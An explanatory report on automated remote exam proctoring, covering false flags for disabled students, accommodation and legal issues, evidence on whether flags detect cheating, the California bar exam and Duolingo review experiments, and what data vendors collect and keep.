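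Now suppose that 80% of the students with poor connections have no recording. The researchers would have videos of 92 students in the first group and 68 in the second, with ten flagged students in each. The rates would be 11% and 15%, so a gap of 12 percentage points would look like four. Missing recordings could also exaggerate a gap if they were mostly from the group with fewer flags, but poor connections are more common among students who are already at a disadvantage.

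Fatima and colleagues tested identity checks but left out people who quit midway, some of them for technical reasons. The rejection rate was above 10% for every product, even without counting these people, some of whom may have had the most trouble.

Software can also skew the evidence by failing to record some people. Cook and colleagues did not test detectors on the worse kiosk's pictures because that kiosk had failed to photograph many of the people with darker skin. Any detector would have looked fairer on the remaining pictures. A proctoring company that trains or tests its models on past exam videos could overlook this problem, because a student who never gets past the startup check leaves no exam video. To avoid this, companies and universities would have to compare failed logins and missing recordings, as well as flags, across groups of students.

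## How does the monitoring treat disabled students?

Better cameras and face detectors cannot prevent every false flag. For example, even a perfect eye tracker could flag a student with nystagmus for looking away, because the condition makes the eyes move involuntarily. In interviews, disabled students have described being flagged for repetitive movements, leaning towards the screen and using a magnifier, and one had an exam stopped halfway. But nobody appears to have published figures on how often the software flags disabled students compared with others.

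### Why ordinary behaviour can look suspicious

Automated proctoring assumes that an honest student sits still and silent, looks at the screen and uses only the exam program. Healthy Debate's *‘Foolproof’ exam software creating barriers for students with disabilities* (2021) lists even slight eye, head or body movements among the behaviours that proctoring treats as abnormal.

Some disabled students cannot take a remotely proctored exam. A tic can turn the head away from the camera, and rocking can move the face out of the picture. Many autistic people and people with ADHD repeat movements or sounds (stim), often to stay calm or concentrate. A student with dyslexia may read the questions aloud and trigger a flag for speech. A screen reader, which speaks the text on the screen for blind users, can trigger the same flag, and a locked-down browser may block it because it is a separate program.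 Some glucose monitors send their readings to a phone, which exam rules usually ban. A student with a bowel condition may have to leave the room without warning.

The video rarely shows the reason for a student's behavior, so a reviewer who doesn't know about the disability may misread it as easily as the software does.

*Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) concludes that disabled students are more likely to be flagged. This is plausible for students whose condition affects how they move or what equipment they use, but the report gives no flag rates. It also suggests that face recognition may work less well for people who have albinism or unusual bone structure, or who have had facial surgery. NIST had not tested this, so the size of any gap is unknown.

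Extra time, a common accommodation for disabled students, also gives the software more time to flag them by mistake. Suppose a student has a 20% chance of a false flag in each hour, independent of the other hours. The chance of at least one false flag is 36% in a two-hour exam, but 49% if the student gets 50% extra time.

### Interviews with 16 disabled students

The 2025 study by Kwapisz and colleagues is the most detailed account of how disabled students experience this monitoring. The team interviewed 16 students at American colleges and universities, all of whom had official test accommodations and had used online proctoring in the previous two years. The team recruited five from its own university and the rest through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Fifteen had a mental health condition, seven a learning disability, seven a physical disability and three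 a visual impairment, and many had more than one of these.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, discussed the labels and grouped them into three themes: anxiety and the mental effort it adds, the trade-offs students accept, and the ways proctoring conflicts with their privacy values. This method relies on the researchers' interpretation, and they say the results cannot be generalised to all disabled students. They also defined proctoring broadly, counting lockdown browsers without a camera, and some participants took exams at testing centres, so not every account is about a webcam at home.

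#### Flags and the fear of flags

Two participants gave the clearest accounts of actual flags. A proctoring system had flagged one for stimming and for moving out of the frame. The other has trouble seeing the screen, so she leans towards it and uses a magnifier. One of her exams ended halfway through because she had reached the maximum number of flags. She explained the reason to the live proctor, who replied that they were just following procedure. She was allowed to retake the exam, and a more lenient proctor flagged her less often, so in her case the human review that is supposed to catch the software's mistakes depended on the proctor.

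She also said she usually got more flags than the classmates she had asked. The researchers relied on participants' accounts and did not compare flag reports, so the study cannot show how common this is.

In many of the other accounts, students feared being flagged. One worried about glancing at scrap paper that the exam allowed, another about closing their eyes to remember something, and a third about opening an online textbook during an open-book exam. None of them reported being flagged for this. The interview questions may have prompted these worries, since one example question was what students do to avoid being accused of cheating, which assumes that they do something.

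Fear can still affect an exam. Seven participants said that monitoring, or the effort to control their behaviour, made it harder to focus. One, who bites her nails, put a sign on the wall telling herself to keep her hands out of her mouth. A student with ADHD tried to stay still, which was even harder when anxious, and then worried about what the people watching would think. The student with the magnifier hurried through her exams to leave less video and fewer flags for her instructor to review. A student with extra time who did this would lose the benefit of that accommodation.

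The monitoring also kept some students from looking after themselves. One needed to change a wet diaper but could not find a way to tell the proctor, so she finished the exam without changing it. A blind student at a testing centre did not know whether the room had cameras, which a sighted student could have checked by looking around.

Several participants thought proctoring was necessary to prevent cheating, and one was glad not to see the proctor staring back. But 14 of the 16 named information they would feel vulnerable sharing, most often the inside of their home.

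#### What the researchers propose

Kwapisz and colleagues want proctoring software to tell students more about what it does. The software could have a short privacy label, like the nutrition label on food, and a signal, usable by blind students too, that indicates what kind of monitoring is happening. Universities would first decide whether an exam needs proctoring, then give students a chance to consent. These proposals draw on contextual integrity, the idea that information should be shared only in ways that suit the setting it came from.

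The team also suggests building calming routines such as meditation into the software, to encourage students to close their eyes instead of making them worry about doing so. They want developers to plan for accessibility and privacy from the start. They criticise current systems for working badly with accessibility tools and for giving students no way to explain their needs.

The researchers have not tested these ideas. Calming routines may help anxious students, but they would not have helped the student with the magnifier. She needed a proctor who knew about the magnifier and a system that did not count using it towards the limit.

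#### How a university could measure the problem

A university could compare flags for students registered with its disability office to those for other students in the same exam, much as the Louisville team did for skin tone. It would have to look at different conditions separately and count the students it had exempted from proctoring, who may have been the most likely to be flagged.

### How accommodations work in practice

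A student usually gives medical evidence to the university's disability office, which decides which adjustments to approve. Someone then has to enter any extra time in the exam platform, allow the student's assistive software and tell the proctor about breaks or movements to expect. Depending on the product, the instructor may also be able to make the flagging less sensitive or turn off the camera.

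According to ProctorU's *Accessibility Accommodations and Process Exceptions*, its platform supports magnifiers and three common screen readers, has fields for recording accommodations and can adapt the exam process to them. But proctors may not follow approved accommodations. Courtney Bergan, who has PTSD and low vision, took the LSAT through ProctorU with approved breaks for the toilet and medication. According to Bergan's account in the report by Brown and colleagues, the proctor refused to allow either and said Bergan had to stay in view of the camera. By the last section, Bergan was just clicking through answers because the need for the toilet was so urgent.

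Participants in the 2025 study had similar trouble. One had to request accommodations again for every exam, and another lost some of the time allowed. But one student was able to opt out of video monitoring after telling the disability office that being watched made it hard to concentrate.

Universities found accommodations particularly difficult when teaching first moved online. *Supporting Students with Disabilities during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aquino and Scott, 2023) reports a May 2020 survey of 535 American disability office staff, in which 62% said students had difficulty getting test accommodations remotely and a similar share reported difficulty with assistive technology. By January 2021, staff said things had improved, and over 90% thought their offices were handling requests effectively. They were judging their own work, and some students disagreed. In *What Happened Next?*, a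 study of disabled students during the pandemic, 11 participants said their accessibility office could have adapted accommodations or communicated with teaching staff better. When exams moved online, one student who had always used a special testing room was told to work something out with her professors.

#### Why asking can feel risky

Remote proctoring can force students to disclose a disability to more people. In an exam hall, a student might tell only the disability office and perhaps the instructor. At home, a student who needs to take a painkiller may have to explain it to a stranger on a recording, as one participant in the 2025 study did. That participant sometimes also emailed the instructor afterwards. Other participants did not want a proctor to see them struggling or to think they were "dumb".

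Keeping quiet about a disability is risky too, because an explanation given after a student is flagged can sound like an excuse. Jordan Berger, who took a remote bar exam, told Washington Lawyer (2021) that she had asked a doctor to observe her fidgeting because she knew no other way to prove she wasn't cheating.

Disabled candidates can face expensive evidence requirements and slow decisions. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2023), which concerns the California bar exam in general, alleges that the State Bar demanded assessments costing thousands of dollars, which insurance did not cover. One candidate with spinal disease learned one day before the withdrawal deadline that the State Bar had refused his request.

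In 2023, California began automatically approving requests from many candidates who had received the same accommodations in an earlier high-stakes exam. For the February 2025 exam, it fully approved 75% of the 643 candidates who requested accommodations and refused 8% outright, according to the State Bar of California's *2026 Annual Report on Access Issues at Bar Exam Test Sites* (2026).

### What American law requires

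The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act prohibit disability discrimination by universities. Which law applies depends on whether a university is public or private and whether it receives federal money, according to the Great Lakes ADA Center. The ADA also covers professional exams. A test must measure a candidate's knowledge or ability instead of their disability, and the test provider must respond to accommodation requests in time for the candidate to take the test. The provider can ask only for evidence it reasonably needs.

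The U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in November 2024, applied Section 504 to proctoring. It describes an imaginary student who fails an exam because the software flags eye movements caused by a vision impairment. She asks to avoid the software, but the university ignores the request and threatens to expel her if it happens again. The department said a complaint like this would justify opening an investigation. It has since rescinded the guidance, though Section 504 still applies.

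The main court case about proctoring and disability concerned access to a remote exam. In September 2020, three disabled law graduates sued the State Bar of California for telling them to take the bar exam in person during the pandemic while other candidates could take it at home. One needed unscheduled toilet breaks, and another could not look at a screen for long and needed the exam on paper. According to their *Complaint* (2020), the remote exam also excluded people who used dictation software or screen readers.

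In return, the graduates offered to accept more surveillance by filming their workspace with a second device, explaining each unscheduled break and scanning the bathroom before using it. The State Bar refused. Law360 reported that Judge Beeler ruled the remote accommodations would impose an "undue burden" on the State Bar, citing the safety and security problems of running the exam that October. The graduates appealed, and Brown and colleagues described the case as still pending in May 2022. No court appears to have decided whether flagging a student for behaviour caused by a disability is discrimination.

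Many candidates in California's February 2025 bar exam, which could be taken remotely or in person, had trouble with software that froze or submitted answers too early. The State Bar of California hired a research organisation to review the cases of the 121 candidates with accommodations who had failed. It concluded that the vast majority had received the accommodations they were promised, apart from extra time they may have lost to technical faults. That is a large exception, because many disabled candidates rely on extra time. The review also left out candidates who lost some of their extra time but still passed.

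### When an exam at home helps

Exam halls can be much worse than home for some disabled people. The candidate with spinal disease took the February 2023 bar exam in person on a metal folding chair and was not allowed to stand in the exam area. At lunch, he lay on the floor of a hotel lobby to relieve the pain. At home, he could have used his own chair, though he would still have needed the proctor to let him stand.

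One student in the 2025 study took a quiz from a hospital bed and said online exams let people who would once have dropped out take part. In *Online Learning is a Rollercoaster*, a study of students with learning disabilities, one participant no longer needed the separate room she had used on campus.

*Online exams buffer the anxiety-procrastination-achievement pathway for distance learners with disabilities* (Aydemir, 2026) covered 667 students at a Turkish university, 118 of them disabled, who could choose between online and face-to-face exams. Students who put off their work tended to have lower grades. Among disabled students, a one-standard-deviation increase in procrastination was associated with grades 0.59 standard deviations lower for those who chose face-to-face exams, but only 0.23 lower for those who chose online ones. Exam format made no significant difference to this link among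 other students.

This does not show that online exams raised anyone's grades, since students chose their own format and those who chose online exams may have differed in other ways. The online exams checked identity only at login and had no continuous proctoring, so the study supports letting disabled students take exams at home but provides no evidence for monitoring them during the exam.

Disabled people may soon make up a larger share of remotely proctored candidates, because ACCA and the Law School Admission Council still allow remote exams on only a few grounds, including medical need. Some of the candidates who most need to take exams remotely will also be the most likely to be flagged for their movements, equipment or breaks.

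## Do the flags find cheating?

Filming students probably deters some cheating, but there is little evidence that automated flags catch much of it. When researchers in the Netherlands asked six students to cheat in a test monitored by Proctorio, the software flagged none of them. This weakens the main argument for accepting false flags and recordings of people's bedrooms, which is that proctoring protects honest students.

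### The experiment at the University of Twente

Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, recruited 30 computer science students for a mock exam on a first-year course they had already taken. The university paid them, and nobody's grade depended on the result. Six had to cheat without getting caught. They could choose their own methods and compare ideas, though the team asked for technical methods. Five others had to act nervously by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual, to test whether this triggered false alarms. The remaining 19 took the test normally.

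Proctorio gives each session a suspicion level from 0 to 100 and by default treats 60 or more as high. Nobody reached 60 on the default settings, and one of the cheaters scored 13, among the lowest levels in the group. Only one cheater's level was in the top 20%, the share that a Dutch technical university in Eindhoven recommends checking by hand. The software detected an irregularity in some of the cheaters' sessions, but it detected the same one in many honest students' sessions.

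The team then adjusted the settings separately for each of the six cheaters, already knowing who they were. For three of them, no combination of settings moved them into the top 20%, because the data Proctorio collected did not distinguish them from honest students.

Six staff members also reviewed the recordings without knowing who had cheated. They caught one of the six cheats and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. But they relied on the software to decide where to look. They only spot-checked sessions with a suspicion level of 20 or below, and they found whole recordings so boring that they all ended up clicking through the moments the software had highlighted. So a cheat with a low suspicion level could easily escape the human reviewers too.

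The software did well in one respect. It did not rate any honest student as highly suspicious, including the five who acted nervously.

Six cheaters are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. Software that caught 30% of such students would miss all six about 12% of the time, but software that caught half of them would miss all six less than 2% of the time. When Motherboard asked Proctorio about the study, its spokesperson David Lux pointed to three others with larger samples from several disciplines. Computer science students are also better than most at technical cheating, but an earlier informal test by the Twente team weakens this objection, because it found that Proctorio could hardly detect simple, non-technical cheating either.

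Most of the students still believed that Proctorio would prevent cheating, so Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo, which has some effect because people think it works. They accept that it rules out the most obvious cheating, such as two students openly working side by side. They suggest that a person watching a small group live, without recording, might deter students just as well.

### Does being watched deter cheating?

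Researchers usually study deterrence by comparing exam scores with and without monitoring. If students score lower on camera, they may be cheating less, but anxiety may also be lowering their scores.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in *Academic dishonesty and monitoring in online exams* (Alguacil, Herranz-Zarzoso and colleagues, 2023). Students in an introductory microeconomics course took the same closed-book final exam online, some with a webcam on and some without. The monitored students scored significantly lower, even after the researchers accounted for previous marks, instructor and other differences. The researchers concluded that cheating explained the gap better than anxiety did. They monitored students over a Google Meet video call, so a camera can apparently deter cheating without software that analyses faces or eye movements.

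Dendir and Maxwell (2020), in *Cheating in online courses*, compared scores in two online courses before and after webcam recording was introduced. The software was Respondus Monitor, and average scores fell by 10% to 20%, according to Bergmans and colleagues' summary. Students' characteristics also predicted their scores better once recording began, as one would expect if cheating had previously helped some weaker students. But the courses had different students before and after the change, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

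Other studies have mostly also found higher scores without proctoring, though the size of the difference varies a lot. Bergmans and colleagues describe a study by Vazquez and colleagues of 974 microeconomics students. In the face-to-face course, unsupervised students scored 11% to 15% higher than those with a live proctor in the room. In the online course, unsupervised students outscored those monitored through ProctorU by 5% on the first exam and 0.8% on the second. *Exam Proctoring in Online Business Education* (Wuthisatian and Thanetsunthorn, 2025) also reports lower scores in the proctored section of an online MBA course.

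By contrast, Hylton, Levy and Dringus (2016), in *Utilizing webcam-based proctoring to deter misconduct in online exams*, found no significant difference in scores between monitored and unmonitored students. The monitored students finished significantly faster, perhaps because they were not looking up answers or because they wanted to get off camera.

Withdrawals can also distort these comparisons. In an experiment by Karim and colleagues, which the Twente paper also summarises, 30% of participants withdrew from the proctored test and 19% from the unproctored one. If would-be cheats and anxious people are the most likely to leave, the remaining participants' scores will understate the camera's effect on both groups.

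Supervision may sometimes increase cheating. OISE, the University of Toronto's education institute, reports that in four randomised field studies with more than 700 university students, students cheated less when researchers trusted them to take an exam unsupervised. The studies have the advantage of measuring cheating directly instead of inferring it from scores. But they compared trust with traditional supervision, so they do not show how webcam monitoring would have affected cheating.

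#### How much cheating is there to deter?

Researchers disagree about how common cheating is in unsupervised exams. Chan and Ahn found that students' scores in unsupervised online exams during the pandemic closely tracked their earlier in-person scores, and suggested that cheating was perhaps uncommon. Newton (2023) replied in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating* that such exams are too insecure to be meaningful. The correlation cannot settle the disagreement, because if every student had gained ten marks by cheating, their ranking and the correlation would have stayed the same.

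AI has since made unsupervised exams much harder to trust. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026) reports on a study by Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, who examined the marks of more than 500,000 students at a Texas university between 2018 and 2025. He found that the number of A grades in some courses had risen by nearly a third since ChatGPT arrived, and that the rise was most common where students did written work at home.

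At Brown University, the economist Roberto Serrano allowed take-home exams in spring 2026, then suspected that students had used AI and ordered an in-person final. Scores fell by 50%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Scores Fell 50%* (2026). Other factors may explain some of the drop. The course had attracted 86 students instead of the usual 30 or fewer, probably because of the take-home exams, and the final may have been harder than the midterm. Neither case involved webcams, so they support supervision in general more than proctoring software.

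### What a flag means when few students cheat

Even fairly accurate software will mostly flag honest students if few students cheat. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 students cheat, and that the software flags half of those 30 and 10% of the other 970. It will flag 15 cheaters and 97 honest students. Only 15 of the 112 flagged students, or 13%, have cheated.

In general, if a share *c* of students cheat, and the software flags a share *s* of the cheaters and a share *f* of the honest students, the share of flagged students who cheated is *cs* / (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*). A flag raises the chance that a student cheated from 3% to 13%, but an instructor who treats it as proof will be wrong about seven times out of eight. The software also does not flag the other 15 cheaters.

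Now suppose the software's false alarm rate is twice as high for one group of students as for others, perhaps because it often fails to find their faces. The table compares 1,000 students from that group with 1,000 others, assuming both groups cheat equally often.

| | 10% false alarm rate | 20% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats flagged | 15 | 15 |
| Honest students flagged | 97 | 194 |
| All students flagged | 112 | 209 |
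| Share of flagged students who cheated | 13% | 7% |

An honest student in the second group is twice as likely to get a flag, and a flag in that group is only about half as likely to be right. An instructor who gives every flag the same weight will therefore treat the second group unfairly, even without prejudice.

Software may catch fewer than the assumed half of all cheats, given the Twente result and the Louisville recordings, where Respondus Monitor gave eight of the 12 possible cheats a low priority score. The assumed share of students who cheat matters just as much. If 300 of the 1,000 cheated, the software would flag 150 of them and 70 honest students, so 68% of the flagged students would have cheated. A university rarely knows how many of its students cheat, so it cannot use the software's error rates alone to work out how much to trust a flag.

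### Do instructors watch the recordings?

The human review that companies present as the safeguard against errors often doesn't happen. When ProctorU (2021) announced that it would stop selling proctoring without human proctors, it said that schools and test providers reviewed only about 11% of the sessions its AI tools had marked as suspicious. It also cited an audit at the University of Iowa that found a similar figure, 14%.

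Sources disagree about what the Iowa figure measures. ProctorU describes it as the share of flagged sessions that faculty reviewed, but EFF, an American digital rights group, describes it as the share of faculty members who looked at the results they got from Proctorio. These shares could be very different if a few instructors ran most of the exams. Depending on which description is right, either most flagged sessions went unreviewed or most faculty members did not look at their results.

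ProctorU gave two other reasons for its decision. It said that AI-only proctoring made it easier to implicate students unfairly, since software may flag someone for rubbing their eyes or because a dog barks, which a trained person would ignore. It also said that reviewing was too much work for instructors, estimating that a one-hour exam for a class of 150 can take nine hours to review. That is less than four minutes per student, so the instructor would still not see most of the video.

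ProctorU sells live human proctors, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise these problems. But it had also been selling the service it was criticising, and the review rate came from its own customers. In an opinion piece for Times Higher Education, the company said AI had looked like "a lifeboat in the storm" because the industry struggled to find enough live proctors when universities all moved online at once.

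If an instructor ignores an unreviewed flag, nothing happens to the student, though the university has paid for recordings that nobody uses. But an instructor who acts on the flag without watching the video may punish an honest student because a dog barked. EFF argues that instructors have clearly been acting on flags without review, perhaps most of the time. The review rates do not support "most of the time", because they measure only how often people watched recordings, not how often they punished students without watching.

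### The California bar exam of October 2020

Many flags can remain even after people review them, as California's first remote bar exam shows. According to the State Bar of California, 8,920 people took the exam online. The software flagged 3,190 of them, or 36%. Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020) reports that the reasons included food or a phone in the room and looking away from the screen.

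The State Bar sent 432 notices of possible violations. By January 8, 2021, it had upheld 47 and six were still pending, according to ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*. The 47 were about 11% of the notices and fewer than 2% of the original flags. An admissions official said that more than 3,000 flags was "not alarming" for an exam of that size, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One*.

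These figures do not give an exact false alarm rate. The State Bar required "clear and convincing evidence", so it may have dropped some cases in which the candidate did cheat, and some notices it upheld may have been for breaking a rule rather than cheating. The figures also exclude candidates who cheated but were not flagged by the software.

ExamSoft supplied the software for the October exam, but other states handled their exams very differently. New York investigated only 13 of its 5,150 candidates and had closed nine of those cases without further action, whereas California sent notices to almost 5% of its online candidates. Candidates in California are unlikely to have cheated so much more often, so most of the difference probably came from the rules and the reviewers. Greg Sarab, whose company Extegrity also makes bar exam software, suggested that some states might have ignored harmless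 behaviour, such as a glance away from the screen, while others acted on it.

A notice could harm a candidate even if the State Bar later withdrew it. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that candidates who contested a notice had to wait for their October scores and could not take the February exam while the matter was pending. Several law school deans asked the State Bar to let these candidates take it anyway.

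Accounts also differ on how carefully people checked the flags before the notices went out. Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the accused candidates, said that the State Bar had issued notices without anyone reviewing the flagged files, which "panicked so many applicants unnecessarily". A State Bar spokesperson said that staff had reviewed the flagged videos first, and that managers then reviewed those that led to notices. Complaints in the notices included eyes intermittently out of the camera's view and audio that did not work. A reviewer could confirm both problems from the recording without learning whether the candidate had cheated.

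### The Honorlock case

Involving a person may also fail to protect a student in an ordinary course. *Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm, and a Professor She Had Never Met* (Hill, 2022) describes a teenager taking biology at a Florida community college. Honorlock had flagged her for acting suspiciously during an exam that February. She wrote to The New York Times that she was a Black woman who had been "wrongfully accused of academic dishonesty by an algorithm".

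Hill found that the case involved several people and the college's bureaucracy as well as Rekognition, Amazon's face analysis software, which Honorlock used for face detection. The case shows that face detection alone can contribute to an accusation of cheating, though it does not establish that the software treated her differently because of her skin colour. The professor had never met her, so he could not compare what the video showed with how she usually behaved.

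### What trained proctors do with false alarms

Duolingo says that trained proctors review every session of the Duolingo English Test, a remote proficiency test, so flags do not go unread. But in an experiment by three of the company's researchers, those proctors accepted half of the false alarms they saw.

Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, used an alert for copy-typing, which means typing out text from another source instead of composing it. The software looks for this in keystroke rhythm. The researchers chose 170 finished sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found anything wrong and attached a fake alert to each. The proctors reviewed them among real cases, without knowing about the experiment. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the fake alerts could not harm them.

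The proctors rejected only 50% of the fake alerts. Duolingo's guidelines listed irregular typing as evidence of copy-typing, so a proctor could confirm an alert about typing by pointing to the same typing. Duolingo then removed irregular typing from the list, added the visible presence of an outside source, and told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second experiment with another 170 sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

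The results also differed by the test taker's nationality.

| Test takers | Fake alerts rejected, old guidelines | Fake alerts rejected, new guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian and French | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Under the old guidelines, proctors upheld most of the false alarms against Chinese test takers. The new guidelines greatly reduced that gap, but Indian test takers were still significantly worse off than Western ones. Each experiment had only 15 to 30 people per group, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The two experiments also took place several months apart and used different sessions, so other factors may have contributed to the improvement.

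The stricter guidelines may have let some cheaters through. Proctors rejected 13% of real alerts under them, up from 9%, though nobody knows how many of those alerts were correct.

*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, an earlier study by Belzak and two other colleagues, found that proctors favoured test takers of similar nationality in their ordinary decisions too, but found no such bias by gender or age. Decisions based on AI signals seemed less prone to this bias than those based on human judgement alone, but the researchers said this needed more study. So removing the software would not necessarily make proctoring fairer.

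This bias would affect some test takers more than others. About 70% of Duolingo's proctors are in the Americas or Europe and 13% are in Asia, while Chinese and Indian test takers are among the largest groups. Hiring more proctors in Asia might help, though neither study tested this.

Human review works best when the software raises few false flags. If reviewers rejected 71% of the 97 false flags in the example of 1,000 students, they would still uphold 28, more than the 15 correct flags. Duolingo estimates that its copy-typing alert flags about 1% of test takers who are not copying. At that rate, the example would have about ten false flags, and reviewers would uphold about three.

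### What a webcam cannot see

A laptop's camera usually shows only the student's head and shoulders. The reviewers at Twente could not see what students were doing below the chest, and they found the room scans of little use because students moved the camera too fast or left out the desk. A room scan also shows only what was there when the student made it.

A second camera can show more of what a student is doing, but it also records more of their home. Stapleton and Blanchard (2022), in *Work In Progress*, had students at the University of Florida place a webcam to one side, where it could film their head, torso, arms and desk. Many students thought this would catch cheating better, and some liked being able to look down at scratch paper without leaving the frame. But they found the camera hard to set up, and one had to rearrange the furniture. The study measured only students' opinions,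 not whether the extra camera catches more cheating.

*Watching the watchers* explains another limit. Remote proctoring software runs on the student's own computer, which the university does not control, so the information the software gets from it is not fully reliable. An exam hall can avoid this problem by providing its own machines or using paper.

AI glasses have made visual checks harder in 2026 because they can look much like ordinary glasses. *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero* (Liu, 2026) reports on their use by students in Asia. South Korean universities revised their exam rules after a string of cases, according to *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble to update exam rules* (Jung, 2026). Ian Bauckham, head of England's exams regulator, Ofqual, warned that wearable technology poses problems that traditional invigilation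 was never designed to handle. The most common form of student malpractice in England's exams already involved devices (*Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns*, The News International, 2026).

Returning to exam halls will not by itself stop cheating with AI glasses. An invigilator can inspect a pair by hand, but a remote proctor has only the video. An assessment expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) called a case in New Zealand "the tip of the iceberg" and warned that banning the technology would not solve the problem with assessment. A ban on all glasses would exclude students who cannot read the screen without them. If software instead flagged everyone who wore glasses, nearly all the students it flagged would be honest, and older face detectors already have trouble detecting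 some of them.

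## What is recorded, and how does being watched affect students?

After a proctored exam, the university and its proctoring company may have video of the student's face and room, audio, a screen recording and a photograph of an identity card. The university usually decides who can watch the video and how long to keep it. Many students find being recorded intrusive and some become anxious, but researchers have not shown that the anxiety lowers their marks.

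### What the companies collect

Respondus's privacy policy, updated in June, lists the data the company handles for Respondus Monitor (Respondus, 2026). Besides the recordings and photographs, this includes the student's name, the names of the course and exam, and the grade. If the instructor asks for an identity card, the photograph of it may also reveal the student's address, sex, national origin and passport number.

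The software also derives data from the video. To check that the same person stays at the computer, Respondus Monitor makes a template of the student's face at the start and compares it with any face that appears later. Respondus says this template exists only in the temporary memory of the student's computer, has no name attached and disappears when the exam ends. Universities can turn the feature off. The company accepts that some laws may still treat the template as biometric information, meaning data about a person's body that can identify them.

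Proctorio now offers a similar option, called Continuity Check. Proctorio's *Privacy Notice* (2026), last changed in October, still describes the company's ordinary face and gaze checks as detection only. Continuity Check, however, measures the positions of the student's eyes and mouth, then periodically compares the face on camera with those measurements. The measurements also stay in the computer's memory and disappear after the exam.

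A university can also have an outside company check identity documents for Proctorio. That company may create a biometric template from a selfie, and it can keep biometric data for its own fraud prevention. Proctorio keeps a coded version of the identity card number for up to 12 months. If someone presents the same card at more than one institution, Proctorio detects the match and notifies both. A match can be innocent, since some students take courses at two universities.

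Meazure Learning (2026), which runs ProctorU and Examity, may collect facial recognition data, typing patterns and answers to identity questions. It may also handle medical records, marriage licences and Social Security numbers if the examining organisation requires them. It says its identity-checking providers delete biometric data immediately after each analysis.

The data a company collects during an exam depends on the settings. UCLA reports that Respondus Monitor gained a screen-only option in August 2025 and support for a second camera in February 2026. An instructor can therefore record only the screen or film the student from two angles.

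### Who holds the recordings, and for how long

The three companies differ most in whether their own staff can watch stored recordings. ProctorU's retention period comes from its support page, and the rest of the table comes from the policies above.

| Product | Who can watch stored recordings | How long the company keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Respondus Monitor | University staff, and company staff for some purposes | The university decides |
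| Proctorio | Only people the university approves | The university decides, with a default limit of 30 days after its contract ends |
| ProctorU | University staff and company staff | One year, unless the university asks for less |

Proctorio encrypts its recordings, and only the university has the keys, which protects stored video from the company's staff. Staff may still see some of what the camera shows during an exam. A support agent can request webcam images if a student fails the face check three times, and Proctorio sometimes supplies live proctors.

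University notices can omit some of the people whom the company's policy allows to view recordings. At Grand Valley State University in Michigan, *Student Privacy and Security* tells students that only instructors on the course can watch their Respondus recordings. Under the 2026 policy, however, Respondus staff may also review them to fix technical problems, improve the product or investigate violations of its terms. An older notice, Ontario Tech's *Respondus FAQ*, also mentions outside researchers working for the company, who would not see the student's name, course or grades. Removing the name gives limited protection when the video shows the student's face and home.

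ProctorU's further uses of exam data are even harder to establish. Its support page says the company uses exam data only for proctoring and never markets to test takers. But Meazure Learning's privacy notice gives a single list of uses for personal information, which includes training proctors, developing products and marketing. The notice also covers website visitors and job applicants, so some of these uses may not apply to exam recordings, but a student would have trouble working out which ones do.

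Recordings may also outlast the company's deletion date. Instructors can download video from Respondus Monitor, and IRIS Invigilation's *Privacy Policy* allows universities to keep copies after the company's one-year period. Lawsuits can delay deletion. In 2021, Respondus was asking a federal judge to let it destroy videos that might be relevant to cases against it, according to Biometric Update's *3 proctoring app makers fidget as they are tested*.

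### What the software can do on a student's computer

Burgess and colleagues reverse-engineered four law-exam programs for *Watching the watchers* and found that exam software can keep some of its control over a computer after the exam.

Examplify installs a system service, a background program with extensive access to the computer. The service keeps running after the student closes Examplify and logs the applications in use to a debugging file. Once the student reopens Examplify, it uploads this file periodically, so the vendor can learn what the student was running before the exam began. The service also regularly contacts the vendor's server to check for updates.

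Two of the other programs, Exam4 and ILG Exam360, also install a service but stop it when the exam ends normally. The fourth, Electronic Blue Book, does no background monitoring once the student closes it. The team found that none of the four copied the contents of the clipboard before clearing it or captured browser traffic, and only ILG Exam360 took screenshots. The vendors may have changed their software since the study came out in 2022.

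Students can't easily find out what the software records. The vendors forbid them to reverse-engineer it, and Burgess and colleagues found the privacy policies vague or contradictory. Exam4's policy, for example, said the program accessed only data created by taking the exam, but also that it monitored what the student did during the exam.

Browser extensions raise a similar concern. Balash and colleagues examined eight of them for *Examining the Examiners* and found that Proctorio's requested the most permissions, at 22. Honorlock's could activate on any web address containing "courses" before "quizzes", even if the student wasn't taking an exam. Permissions show only what an extension could do, however. Proctorio says it needs access to websites so that it can run wherever the university holds its exams, and that it records the screen only during the exam and its review.

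Many students leave a proctoring extension installed after the exam. Of the 65 survey participants who had installed one, only 31 said they had removed or disabled it afterwards, while 32 of the 36 who had installed a separate program uninstalled it. An extension is easier to forget, and any security flaw in it remains on the computer. Balash and colleagues recommend that universities check the software for known flaws and install separate proctoring programs only on computers they lend to students.

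### Data breaches

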